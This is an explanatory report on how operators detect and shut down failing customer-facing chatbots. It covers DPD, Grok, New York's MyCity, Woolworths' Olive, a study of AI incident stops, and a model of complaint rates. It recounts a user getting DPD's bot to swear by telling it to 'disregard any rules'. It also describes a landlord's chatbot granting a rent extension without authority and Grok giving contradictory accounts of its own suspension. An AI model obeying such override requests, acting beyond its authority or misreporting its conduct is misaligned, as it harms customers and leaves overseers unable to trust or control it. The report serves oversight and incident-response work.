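# Kill switches for deployed chatbots: detecting and stopping a failing AI system when customers are the first to notice

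## What does it mean to switch off a chatbot?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Many companies use one to answer customers' questions about parcels, flights or bills. Newer chatbots generate their replies with a large language model, a type of AI system trained on very large amounts of human writing. Such a model can give false, abusive or dangerous replies, and it can keep giving them to every customer who asks. The company that offers the chatbot (the operator) then needs a way to stop it. A kill switch is any prepared means of quickly disabling all or part of a deployed AI system. The response gap is the time from the system's first bad output to the moment that output has verifiably stopped.

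### DPD, January 2024

In January 2024 the parcel firm DPD disabled part of its British customer-service chatbot after the bot swore at a customer and mocked the company. The customer, Ashley Beauchamp, was looking for a missing parcel. By his account in Sky News' *DPD customer service chatbot swears and calls company 'worst delivery firm'* (2024), the bot could not tell him anything about the parcel, pass him to a human or give him the call centre's number. He then tried to find out what it could do, and it produced a joke and then poems about how useless it was. It also complied when he told it to swear and to "disregard any rules", instructions quoted in *Delivery firm's AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company* (Gregory, 2024).

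Beauchamp posted screenshots on X on Thursday 18 January. In a post reproduced by Science Times (2024), he wrote that he had taken them "just now" and had spent ten minutes with the bot, so he probably complained on the same day as the conversation. The BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* is the main source for the sequence of events: an update made the bot behave unexpectedly, a customer noticed, and word spread on social media before DPD changed the bot. One post drew 800,000 views in 24 hours. DPD told reporters that "the AI element was immediately disabled" and blamed an error after a system update. Customers with a tracking number could still reach human operators by telephone and WhatsApp.

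The BBC does not report what time the update, the first bad reply or the shutdown happened, and DPD did not say in its statement when it noticed the fault. The update probably went live on Thursday, the day of Beauchamp's conversation. DPD said it happened "yesterday", and Gregory has DPD speaking on Saturday 20 January. That would put the update on Friday, a day after the screenshots appeared, which cannot be right if the update caused the fault. More likely, DPD first gave the statement on Friday and newspapers repeated it the next morning.

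"Immediately" is also hard to interpret, because DPD did not say what event it was counting from. The word fits the BBC's account if DPD meant immediately after it learned of the problem, but not if it meant immediately after the error, since the posts had time to spread first.

### The parts of a production chatbot

DPD's phrase "the AI element" implies that the chat service had other elements, as chatbots in live use generally do. DPD has not published a diagram of its system, but the British government has described one of its bots in some detail in *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record from October 2025 by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). GOV.UK Chat uses published government guidance to answer questions.

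A user types a question into the GOV.UK app, which is the interface. Software first rejects the question if it contains anything that looks like an email address, telephone number or card number. A language model then sorts the question by type. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives greetings, requests for advice and genuine questions about guidance as examples, each with its own way of responding. For a genuine question, the system searches an index of roughly 100,000 government pages, cut into about 700,000 passages, and gives the closest matches to the model. The model also receives a system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions an operator gives it before any user writes. Here, the prompt tells it to rely only on GOV.UK guidance. The model drafts an answer, and a language model then checks the draft for tone, quality and unwanted advice. The user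 sees the answer only if it passes.

Anthropic owns the model, and the government uses it through Amazon's cloud. In this common arrangement, a provider supplies the model and an operator builds the service around it. The operator can stop sending questions to the model but cannot repair the model itself.

GOV.UK Chat takes no actions on a user's behalf. Commercial bots often also have tools that let the model look up a delivery or change a booking, and a way to hand the conversation to staff. An operator can intervene in each part of the system.

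| Part | What it does | What the operator can disable there |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Shows the chat window in an app or on a website | The window itself, so that nobody can start a conversation |
| System prompt | Gives the model its standing instructions | A task or topic, by rewriting the instructions, if the model obeys them |
| Retrieved documents | Supply the facts for an answer | A wrong page, or every page on one subject |
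| Model | Generates the text | All requests to the model, with scripted replies in their place |
| Filters | Check single messages and block some | A filter that is itself faulty, at the price of losing its protection |
| Connected tools | Look up or change customer records | One tool, such as refunds, while the conversation continues |
| Human handover | Passes the user to staff | The route to staff, though in an emergency the operator will usually want to widen it |

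A partial stop disables one feature, topic or tool, or turns the chatbot off for one group of users, while the rest keeps running. The fallback is whatever serves users in the meantime, such as scripted replies or human staff.

The system prompt is the weakest place in the table to attempt a stop. *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that DPD's bot first said it was barred from cursing, then cursed when Beauchamp asked it to. The bot may therefore have had a rule against swearing, in its system prompt or from its training, that a single request overrode. The Decoder's *DPD is the "worst delivery firm in the world"* instead inferred that DPD had added a language model without any safeguards, which DPD has not confirmed. In either case, an operator who adds a stricter instruction is relying on the model to follow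 instructions, which it has just failed to do.

It is unclear what "the AI element" referred to. DPD claimed in its statement that an AI element had worked in the chat for several years. Google Cloud's *DPD UK*, an undated customer story, describes an earlier bot that DPD built on Google's Dialogflow platform. That bot matched each message to a customer intention, such as finding a parcel, and returned a response that DPD's staff had designed. Such a system does not compose an abusive haiku on request, so DPD had probably added a generative model later. The company has not named that model or its supplier.

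A case from Australia shows why it matters to find the faulty part before choosing a switch. In early 2026 Olive, the shopping assistant of the supermarket chain Woolworths, began telling customers about its "mother". According to the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026), the lines appear to have come from scripts that people had written years earlier, rather than from the language model Olive runs on. The system probably triggered them when a user entered something resembling a birthdate. Woolworths removed the scripting "as a result of customer feedback". If it had instead switched off the language model and fallen back on its old scripts, Olive could have kept talking about its mother. Olive also gave wrong prices, probably because of a weak connection between the model and live price data.

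### From the fault to a verified stop

The table below divides such an incident into seven events. The fault enters the system before the response gap begins, since a faulty update may run for a while before a user triggers it. An empty cell in the DPD column means DPD has not published that time.

| Stage | What happens | DPD |
|---|---|---|
| Fault introduced | A change makes the bad output possible | A system update, probably on Thursday 18 January |
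| First bad output | A user receives a bad reply | No later than Beauchamp's conversation, apparently on 18 January |
| First complaint | Someone outside the company reports it | Beauchamp's posts on 18 January are the first known |
| Company aware | A responsible employee learns of it | |
| Decision taken | Someone with authority orders the stop | |
| Switch used | Staff disable the system or a part of it | After the posts had begun to spread, and before Saturday morning |
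| Stop verified | Someone confirms that the bad output has ceased | |

These facts give only a rough upper limit on how long the bot ran with the fault. Sky News reported the shutdown at 09:16 on Saturday 20 January. If the update went live at some point on Thursday, the bot ran with the fault for less than 58 hours, or less than 48 if DPD issued its statement on Friday. The true figure could be a few hours. The response gap ends when someone has checked that the output stopped, and DPD published nothing about a check, so the end of its gap is unknown. A separate check is useful because a switch can miss something, such as conversations users already have open. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that the chatbot seemed to be back online by Monday 22 January, but it is unclear whether the language model had returned with it.

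The three empty cells cover the part of the incident that DPD could have shortened. An outsider cannot tell whether the company took a day to notice the problem, or noticed within the hour and spent a day finding someone with the authority to act, and these failures would need different remedies.

### What a kill switch is not

A filter checks each message separately and can block it before the user sees it, while the service keeps running. GOV.UK Chat's search for card numbers is a filter. A kill switch turns off all or part of the system, regardless of what the next message says. Filters can also fail. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024, and found that malfunctioning content filters accounted for 3.8% of the severe incidents it analysed. Some of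 those filters let harmful text through, and others blocked acceptable messages.

A rollback returns the model, its instructions or its code to an earlier version. It suits a fault introduced by an update, as DPD's apparently was, and it can restore the full service as well as end the bad output. In the same Microsoft data, rollbacks resolved 15.2% of severe incidents. Rewriting code resolved only 7.6%, although code bugs had caused 21.5%, because engineers under time pressure chose quicker remedies first. But a rollback requires an earlier version without the fault. Olive's scripts were years old, so last month's version would have contained them too. The operator may also be unable to reverse the change. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) lists silent updates by the model's provider among the ways a deployed system can go wrong.

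A permanent withdrawal ends the service with no plan for its return. A month before the DPD incident, a car dealership's chatbot agreed to sell a Chevrolet for one dollar, and the BBC reports that the chat feature was then removed. It is unclear from the BBC's account whether this was a withdrawal or a long pause. DPD clearly meant its shutdown as a pause, since the company announced in the same statement that it was updating the disabled element.

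DPD's action was a partial stop. It is unclear whether DPD used a kill switch, which by definition must be prepared in advance, because no public account shows whether its staff had a control ready or improvised one that week.

### Why no alarm goes off

Companies have monitored their web services automatically for decades. A monitor is a process that examines messages or totals and alerts the company when something is wrong. The usual ones count failed requests, measure how long answers take and test whether the server responds at all. Chen and colleagues reproduce an alert from Microsoft that fires when more than 4% of requests fail within 60 minutes. If a chatbot sent every customer an obscene poem for an hour, this alert would not fire. The failure rate would stay at zero, because each request would arrive, the model would run, and the server would deliver text on time with the standard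 code for success.

*FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) divides failures into loud and silent. Loud failures produce error codes or crashes. Silent ones return a success code and pass every standard health check, but the content is wrong. Pandey and Singh found a silent failure in their own testing when two processes handled the same conversation at once. Each read the history, added a turn and wrote the history back, and the second write overwrote the first. Parts of the conversation were then missing from the model's input and its answers got worse, but every request still counted as a success. Only a test that scored the answers themselves revealed the problem. Pandey and Singh conclude that the most severe failures are silent, but their catalogue of five cases, two of them silent, is limited evidence for that conclusion.

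Bajaj's larger count covers 36 incidents on the public record. Of these, 19 (53%) were silent, meaning that no alert fired and people found the fault through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, but 8 of the 13 safety and compliance failures were. That group includes invented legal citations and leaked personal data. The 53% is not a reliable rate for chatbots, because the sample is small, one person labelled it, and it leans towards cases serious enough to reach a court or a regulator. The sample also draws on the inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which dates from 1999 and contains no language model.

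The Microsoft study covers far more incidents. People, whether engineers or customers, detected 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Bad content that triggers no error explains only part of this difference. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. Chen and colleagues class only 14.5% of the severe incidents as "invalid inference", where the service returns a bad result without any error. They write that users often identified and reported these incidents.

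*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of eight weeks of failures in a single AI agent system, reached a similar result under better conditions. The system had thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks, which stopped 87% of known faults from recurring but caught no new ones in advance. The best detector was a person reading the output.

It is not known what monitoring DPD had in place for its chatbot in January 2024. According to Google Cloud, DPD staff used a dashboard to find gaps in the answers of the older Dialogflow version. Detecting the poem would have required a monitor that examines the text of the replies. The Government Digital Service runs live monitoring of that general kind on GOV.UK Chat, which sends possible safety and quality problems to a human reviewer.

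## How often are failing AI systems stopped, and how long does it take?

DPD stopped its chatbot in less than 58 hours. Companies rarely publish such times, so it is hard to judge whether that is quick or slow. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines the simpler question of how often anyone stops an AI system that causes harm.

### A count of 1,213 incidents

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI systems. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the database, whose entries range from chatbots and deepfakes to security robots, self-driving cars and the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. The May 2026 edition held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently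 classify the remaining 1,400. For each incident, the models read the database's summary and up to eight reports. They first classified whether AI was central to the harm or only incidental. This screen removed 187 incidents and left 1,213.

Perez found no stop in 972 of the 1,213 incidents (80%). The system kept running, or the harm was over before anyone intervened. Apologies, internal reviews, later patches and lawsuits did not count as stops. In the other 241 incidents, something interrupted the system.

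| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of the 241 stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off built into the system | 32 | 13% |

Perez uses "kill switch" strictly to mean a technical cut-off that fires inside the system in real time. Staff may also use a kill switch, in the wider sense, to carry out a private decision or comply with a court order, so the 13% is not the share of stops that involved a kill switch in that wider sense.

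Perez then asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that nobody stopped. In 340 incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not available. Nobody had built the necessary technology in 126 of these, and in the other 506 the technology existed but nobody had the legal authority to use it or compel its use. Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle.

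The pattern reverses for physical harms, where technology was the missing element in 51 of 64 incidents. Of those 51, 18 involved chatbots or other conversational systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or harmful medical advice. An operator can switch such a chatbot off at any time, but that protects the user only if someone or something recognises the dangerous conversation while it is happening.

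Perez gives no separate stop rate for chatbots. The closest category is probably "non-agentic" systems, which return an output for a person to act on. Someone or something stopped the system in 17.6% of the 883 non-agentic incidents, compared with 31.7% of the 120 incidents involving "agentic" systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. The non-agentic group also includes tools that have little in common with customer-service bots, so the rate for those bots could be quite different. Perez also warns that the models' labels matched less often for a system's autonomy than for what had stopped it.

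### How far the figures can be trusted

The two models gave the same answer about what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, and about whether a stop was feasible in 60%. These percentages overstate how reliable the coding was. Most incidents had no stop, so two coders who usually answered "no stop" would often agree by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

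A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 for what stopped the system, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 63% of incidents. For feasibility, kappa was only 0.32. Perez notes that kappa can understate agreement when one answer dominates, but there was still a great deal of disagreement about feasibility.

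Disagreement between the models has a fairly small effect on the 80% no-stop figure. Where they disagreed and no other rule settled the coding, Perez assumed that a stop had happened. Assuming no stop in those cases raises the figure to about 86%. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, it is 82.6%. However, the models can also agree on the wrong coding. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which they had agreed and changed the coding of five.

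The definition of a stop is a more serious problem. Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count. In 2016 a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident still counts as having no stop. This definition is reasonable for measuring whether anyone interrupted the harm, but it means that the 80% is not the share of faulty systems that stayed in use. The rule is especially awkward for chatbots, because the harm from a dangerous reply is complete once the user acts on it, while the fault that produced it may produce many more. If a company repaired a chatbot a week after it misled one customer, the incident would probably count as unstopped.

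The database also contains only publicly reported failures. If a company notices a fault within minutes and turns the system off, there may be nothing to report. The true share of failures that someone stops is therefore probably higher than 20%, but nobody knows how much higher because the number of missing incidents is unknown.

The split between 340 unused stops and 632 absent ones is much weaker evidence. If an operator could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to do so, one coder might call the stop available because the operator had the means, while another might call it absent because nobody could force the operator to act. The models' labels differed on this distinction in 273 of the 972 incidents. A company running its own chatbot is in the same position as this operator, so the split is weak evidence about such companies.

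Perez's finding that the missing element was usually legal depends on another convention. The coding rules classify harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, on the ground that a duty to remove the content is missing. Perez tested this by reversing 78 cases that one such rule had settled, and the legal share fell from 80% to 77% or 68%, depending on which category the cases moved to. But the convention appeared in both models' reasoning for 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 counted as technical gaps, only 257 of 632 cases (41%) would remain legal. The rule also covered some incidents in which the operator's own system had produced the content, including posts on X by xAI's chatbot Grok, although a company does not need a new law to stop its own bot from posting.

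### Stops within a day: Tay and Grok

Perez recorded whether a system was stopped, but not how long it took, so estimates of the response gap have to come from individual cases. An early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, before the current generation of large language models. Tay began posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day, by Perez's account. Perez does not give the hour of the first offensive post, or say whether Microsoft's staff or Twitter's users noticed it first. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), which compares Tay with Grok, adds that Microsoft apologised. Both bots seemed to draw on live material from the internet, which made their output harder to predict. Both also posted in public, where strangers could see them fail, whereas each DPD customer saw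 only their own conversation.

Grok replies to users' posts on X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without being prompted to. xAI published an unusually detailed account that Friday, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. According to xAI, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July reactivated obsolete instructions. Its staff "observed undesired responses" the next morning and immediately began investigating. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot on X.

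This puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. Pacific time, or 6 p.m. in New York, which fits Engadget's statement that the replies stopped that evening. If "morning" means between 6 a.m. and noon, xAI took 7 to 13 hours to notice the fault and then another 3 to 9 hours to disable the bot. So a substantial part of the delay came after the company knew about the problem.

xAI's account partly explains what its staff were doing. They ran ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and observing how the output changes, in order to find the lines responsible. One line told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its replies engaging. Together, by xAI's account, these lines led Grok to echo extremist posts in a thread when it should have refused. xAI does not make clear how much of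 this work it did before the shutdown. If it did most of it beforehand, the company was looking for the exact cause while the bot was still posting. Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was simpler: Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

All the times in this sequence come from xAI, and there is some reason to doubt the start time. Gizmodo (2025), reporting on antisemitic output from the upgraded Grok, reproduces a reply about "intentional cultural subversion" that Grok posted on 6 July, a day before the update that xAI blames. Musk had announced improvements to Grok a few days earlier, so an earlier change may have caused that reply, or it may have been a milder problem with a separate cause. If the reply was part of the same failure, the response gap was at least 39 hours instead of 16.

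xAI did not disclose whether its staff found Grok's antisemitic replies through their own checks or through users' complaints. Users criticised the replies while Grok was still active, and it answered them with phrases such as "truth ain't always comfy", Michigan Public reports.

In an earlier incident, users gave the first public warning. In February 2025, Grok temporarily refused to use sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Several users pointed out the instruction responsible before Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, commented on it, according to Fortune (2025). Babuschkin said an employee had changed the system prompt without asking anyone for confirmation.

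In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. Perez classes this as one of only two incidents in the study in which a system resisted attempts to stop it, because Grok did not respond to the first corrections. But Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that someone had probably added text on the subject to the system prompt. If so, Grok was following its instructions, and the remedy was to find and remove them.

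A chatbot's own explanations don't help reconstruct these events. X briefly suspended Grok's account in August 2025 over "inappropriate posts", and when users asked Grok why, it gave at least three contradictory answers, according to Gizmodo (2025).

### Grok in 2026: faults without a clear end

Two later failures of Grok are harder to time, because no report describes a shutdown in either. In early March 2026, Grok produced vulgar attacks on Hinduism and Islam in response to users' prompts. It also falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 people died, and wrote offensive posts about the football disasters at Ibrox and Munich. LatestLY (2026), relaying Sky News, reports that X and xAI opened an urgent investigation and that X began deleting flagged posts. Liverpool and other clubs had asked for the removals. The British government called the posts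 "sickening and irresponsible", and Ofcom, the communications regulator, was monitoring the situation.

Deleting posts removes existing bad output but does not prevent the bot from posting more. LatestLY does not say when the first offensive post appeared, and it does not report that xAI disabled or corrected the bot, so the response time is unknown. LatestLY rates its own article three out of five for reliability because it lacked official confirmation.

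The August 2026 fault was harmless by comparison. Grok answered ordinary questions with strings of unrelated words. Users first noticed this on the morning of Wednesday 19 August in Grok Lite, one version of the service, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time*. On Thursday the company called it a "rare temporary generation glitch" and suggested starting a new chat. The same statement, quoted in The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026), pointed users to a status page that listed all services as fully operational, with no incidents.

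About a day passed between the first reports of Grok's gibberish and the statement. It is unclear when the gibberish ended. Some users said it continued after they refreshed the page, while TechCrunch could not reproduce it. Because the fault was intermittent, one normal answer is weak evidence that it had been fixed. OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, describes the problem as resolved, but the summary is AI-generated and appears to rely on the company's explanation.

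### Woolworths: an old script and a new complaint

Olive, the Woolworths assistant, talked about its "mother". Woolworths says it removed the old scripts behind these remarks after customers complained. The scripts were gone by the time the University of Sydney published its article on 3 March 2026. The article gives no date for the first complaint or the removal, so the delay between them could be anything from hours to weeks.

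The start of the response gap is even less certain. If it began when a customer first saw one of the scripts, the gap may have lasted years. But whoever wrote the scripts probably meant them as harmless "fun facts", and a joke from an obviously scripted bot may not have been a fault. It became a fault when customers expected a capable AI assistant and received personal remarks about its family. Woolworths cannot have monitored for this kind of output, because it had written the scripts on purpose and had not yet recognised them as bad.

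Wrong prices were the more serious error, since they could cost customers money. Uri Gal, the professor who wrote the article, asked Olive for the price of a product. Olive checked whether the item was in stock and explained the collection fees, but gave no clear answer. The Woolworths statement that Gal relays describes a remedy for the scripts about Olive's mother, but not for the prices.

### MyCity: 22 months after the first report

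In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot for business owners as part of MyCity, an overhaul of its digital services. The bot ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 official web pages. On 29 March 2024 two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, published an investigation showing that it regularly gave businesses advice that would lead them to break the law. It said that businesses could take a share of their workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three answers were wrong, though the law makes rare exceptions for landlords.

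The following Tuesday, Mayor Eric Adams confirmed the bot would stay online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes him as saying the city was identifying the problems and would have "the best chatbot system on the globe". His chief adviser compared the bot to early MapQuest, an online map service that had improved with time. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the decision "reckless and irresponsible" in NYU's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

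The city first responded by strengthening the warning on the page, which now said that the bot was a beta product and that visitors should not use its responses as legal or professional advice. But when a reporter asked the bot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. Reporters also asked it a tenant lawyer's question about withholding rent and received two answers that differed sharply from the one he had posted. Staff may already have been changing the bot, or its answers may simply have varied. Either way, correcting individual answers was a slow way to repair a bot that covered all of the city's business law.

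The bot stayed online until after Adams had left office. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said he would remove it to save money. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' coverage and suggested the bot as a possible saving. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a notice that the "beta test has ended".

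The removal came about 22 months, or roughly 16,000 hours, after the first investigation. That is the longest the city could have left the known fault in place, because the bot may have improved in the meantime. The city corrected some answers and appeared to restrict the questions the bot would handle, which would be a partial stop. The errors that The Markup documents date from 2024. However, the bot may have been giving illegal advice since its launch, up to five months before anyone reported it.

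Better detection would not have shortened the delay after March 2024, when a stop was, in Perez's terms, available but not used. The city had a published list of wrong answers, the mayor had read the story and passed it to his staff, and nothing suggests that they lacked the technical means to close the page.

### The intervals compared

Where possible, the table gives the time from the first known bad output to the company's action. For MyCity, it gives the time from the first public complaint. "Company's word" marks intervals for which the company is the only source.

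| Case | Bad output began | First public complaint | Company's action | Time elapsed | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Hour unknown | Unknown | Microsoft took the bot offline | Less than a day | Unknown |
| MyCity, 2023–2026 | Between October 2023 and March 2024 | 29 March 2024 | Stronger warnings within days, removal by 4 February 2026 | About 16,000 hours after the complaint | Journalists, as far as is known |
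| Grok, July 2025 | About 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July (company's word), or possibly 6 July | Before the shutdown on 8 July | xAI disabled the bot on X | 16 hours (company's word), or at least 39 if the reply of 6 July counts | Unclear |
| Olive, early 2026 | Unknown, from scripts several years old | Before 3 March | Woolworths removed the scripts | Unknown | Customers (company's word) |
| Grok, March 2026 | Unknown | By 8 March | X deleted flagged posts | Unknown | Unclear |
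| Grok, August 2026 | Morning of 19 August | 19 August | Statement on 20 August, no shutdown reported | About a day to the statement, end unknown (resolved on the company's word) | Users |

Only two of the six cases have a reasonably firm upper limit on the time to a shutdown, and the only precise figure, 16 hours, was reported by xAI about its own system. No company published evidence that it had checked whether the bad output had ended, so the full response gap is unknown in every case.

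The two quick shutdowns, of Tay and of Grok in July 2025, both followed racist public posts. MyCity's answers were polite, plausible and wrong, and they caused harm only if a business owner followed them. That may be why the mayor could treat them as early problems with a new system. Six well-known cases are too few to show that offensive output brings a faster response than incorrect output, but the difference in response time among these cases is very large.

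### Cases from autumn 2026

President Trump launched a US government chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) reports that by the next day, CNN's fact checker Daniel Dale had found that the bot apparently no longer corrected the president's false claims. If Dale is right, the operator changed the bot's answers within about a day, even though the original answers were accurate. New York City, by contrast, took 22 months to remove a bot that gave illegal advice. These cases suggest that response time depends heavily on how much the people in charge object to the output.

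In two other cases from November, retailers or platforms intervened after journalists reported on a product. Apple removed the companion app Talkie from its App Store after reports of sexual messages to children (Sorace, 2026, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*). NBC News tested the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a talking toy cat for children as young as three, and found that it gave graphic descriptions of sexual violence and massacres. Walmart, Target and Macy's then removed it or promised to (Head Topics, *Walmart, Target and Macy's Remove Contixo AI Pixie-Paw After Graphic Abuse Reports*, an aggregator's summary of the NBC report). By 4 December Amazon had also withdrawn AI toys for children (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers*). Removing a toy from sale protects future buyers, but the manufacturer or the supplier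 of the toy's model would have to switch off the toys that children already own.

A dispute in North Carolina shows how a chatbot's fault can escape notice when its output looks like ordinary business. A tenant who owed about $4,000 in rent exchanged messages with her landlord's management company, Colony Townhome Apartments, and agreed to pay by 30 November. She then received an eviction order, and from 19 November she was living in a hotel. Vedomosti's *Как разбиваются сердца тех, кто влюбился в ИИ-бота* (2026), a Russian newspaper's round-up of AI failures, reports that she had been writing to a chatbot. The messages did not disclose this, and the bot had details such as an unrepaired hole in her bathroom ceiling. The company's employees say the bot granted the extension without their knowledge and had no authority to do so. If that is true, staff began eviction proceedings without having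 read the agreement.

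## Why do complaints arrive late and miss most failures?

The tenant in North Carolina had no reason to complain about the chatbot until the eviction order came, because it had given her what she asked for. A company that relies on complaints to find faults needs a user to notice the fault, take the trouble to report it, and reach someone who can act. If any step fails, the bot keeps running and the next customer encounters the same fault.

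### The expected wait for a useful complaint

Let r be the share of affected users who complain, and s the share of complaints that reach a person able to act. Each bad conversation then has a probability p = r × s of leading to an effective complaint. If the conversations are independent of one another, the number of bad conversations up to and including the first effective complaint follows a geometric distribution, like the number of times one has to roll a die to get a six. The probability that it takes exactly n conversations is (1 − p)^(n − 1) × p, and the average is:

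expected number of bad conversations = 1 / p = 1 / (r × s)

Suppose 2% of affected users complain and 10% of their complaints reach the right person. Then p, the chance that a bad conversation leads to an effective complaint, is 0.002, and the company will have 500 bad conversations on average before it gets one. At 100 bad conversations a day, that takes five days. Half the time the complaint comes within about 350 conversations, but one time in ten it takes more than 1,150, or eleven and a half days.

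In the formula, the number of customers who have a bad conversation before the first effective complaint does not depend on traffic. A company with 10,000 bad conversations a day would get that complaint after 72 minutes on average instead of five days, but 500 customers would still have had a bad conversation by then. A large company that reacts within hours may therefore have no better a complaints system than a small one that takes a week.

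Complaints also take time to write, forward and read. If this takes d days and there are v bad conversations a day, the expected number of bad conversations rises to 1 / (r × s) + v × d. A three-day delay adds 300 bad conversations at the smaller company and 30,000 at the larger one. At a busy service, the handling delay therefore soon matters more than the complaint rate.

Doubling either r or s halves the expected number, but the company has much more control over s. Raising s from 10% to 50% cuts the 500 conversations to 100, even if no additional customer complains.

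The assumption of independence no longer holds when a post goes viral. A complaint that customer service might have ignored reaches journalists and senior managers, as Beauchamp's posts about DPD did, and s jumps to nearly 1. Other users also start looking for the fault. Drug regulators see a similar effect, and *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* lists media attention among the influences on how often people report particular side effects. Dependence can also lengthen the wait, because staff who have dismissed one complaint as the customer's mistake will probably dismiss the next one like it.

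Complaint rates also differ between faults. Suppose half of a chatbot's faults each draw complaints from 3.9% of affected users, and the other half from only 0.1%. The average rate is still 2%, but with s at 10% the expected waits are 256 and 10,000 bad conversations. The average wait is then more than 5,000 bad conversations, about ten times what it would be if every fault had a 2% complaint rate, and nearly all of it comes from the faults that users rarely report.

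### How many users complain?

Nobody appears to have published r for a customer-service chatbot. Measuring it would require knowing how many conversations went wrong, including those no one reported. The closest evidence comes from feedback buttons in other AI assistants.

*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant. Users pressed the "dislike" button 65 times, or in 0.16% of sessions. They complained in words 199 times and dismissed the assistant's answer 187 times. Far more often, they repeated their question (10,337 times) or rephrased it (4,773 times). In another 756 cases, they moved on too quickly to have read the answer.

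The 0.16% understates r because it is a share of all sessions, including those that went well. If each of the 16,317 signals counts as one bad experience, users pressed the button in 0.4% of them, and either pressed it or complained in words in 1.6%. These estimates are crude because people also repeat questions for other reasons. The users had also opted in to sharing their logs, so they may not be typical.

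Google's software engineers seem to give feedback somewhat more often. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) covers 372 of them who used the company's internal coding assistant over nine weeks. They pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns, in 2% of conversations. A language model classified their messages as negative in about 7% of turns. Even if every button press had been a thumbs-down on one of those negative turns, the engineers would have rated only about 8% of them.

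Estimates of how often users express dissatisfaction within a conversation depend heavily on the definition. *WildFeedback* (2024) examined 148,715 multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and found satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of them (dissatisfaction alone in 9.1%). *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) used a broader definition of feedback and found it in 485 of the first 1,000 such conversations in the same collection. A user who types "that's wrong" has complained to the chatbot, but nobody at the company knows unless someone reads the logs.

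Research on ordinary consumer problems gives much higher complaint rates. *Consumer Detriment Survey 2024* (Addario, Beardsworth and colleagues, 2025) found that British consumers took no action over 22% of the problems they had with purchases. When they did act, they contacted the seller in 75% of cases, which implies that sellers heard about roughly 59% of all problems. People who did nothing often thought the problem was not serious enough (27% of those cases) or doubted that they would get a good result (21%).

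A bad chatbot reply often wastes only a minute of the user's time, which may explain part of the difference. But the survey covers only problems that people noticed, so the 59% doesn't account for the first step in reporting a problem, which is noticing it. CTSI, a British professional body for trading standards, points out in its summary of the survey that many consumers may be unaware of the harm they have suffered.

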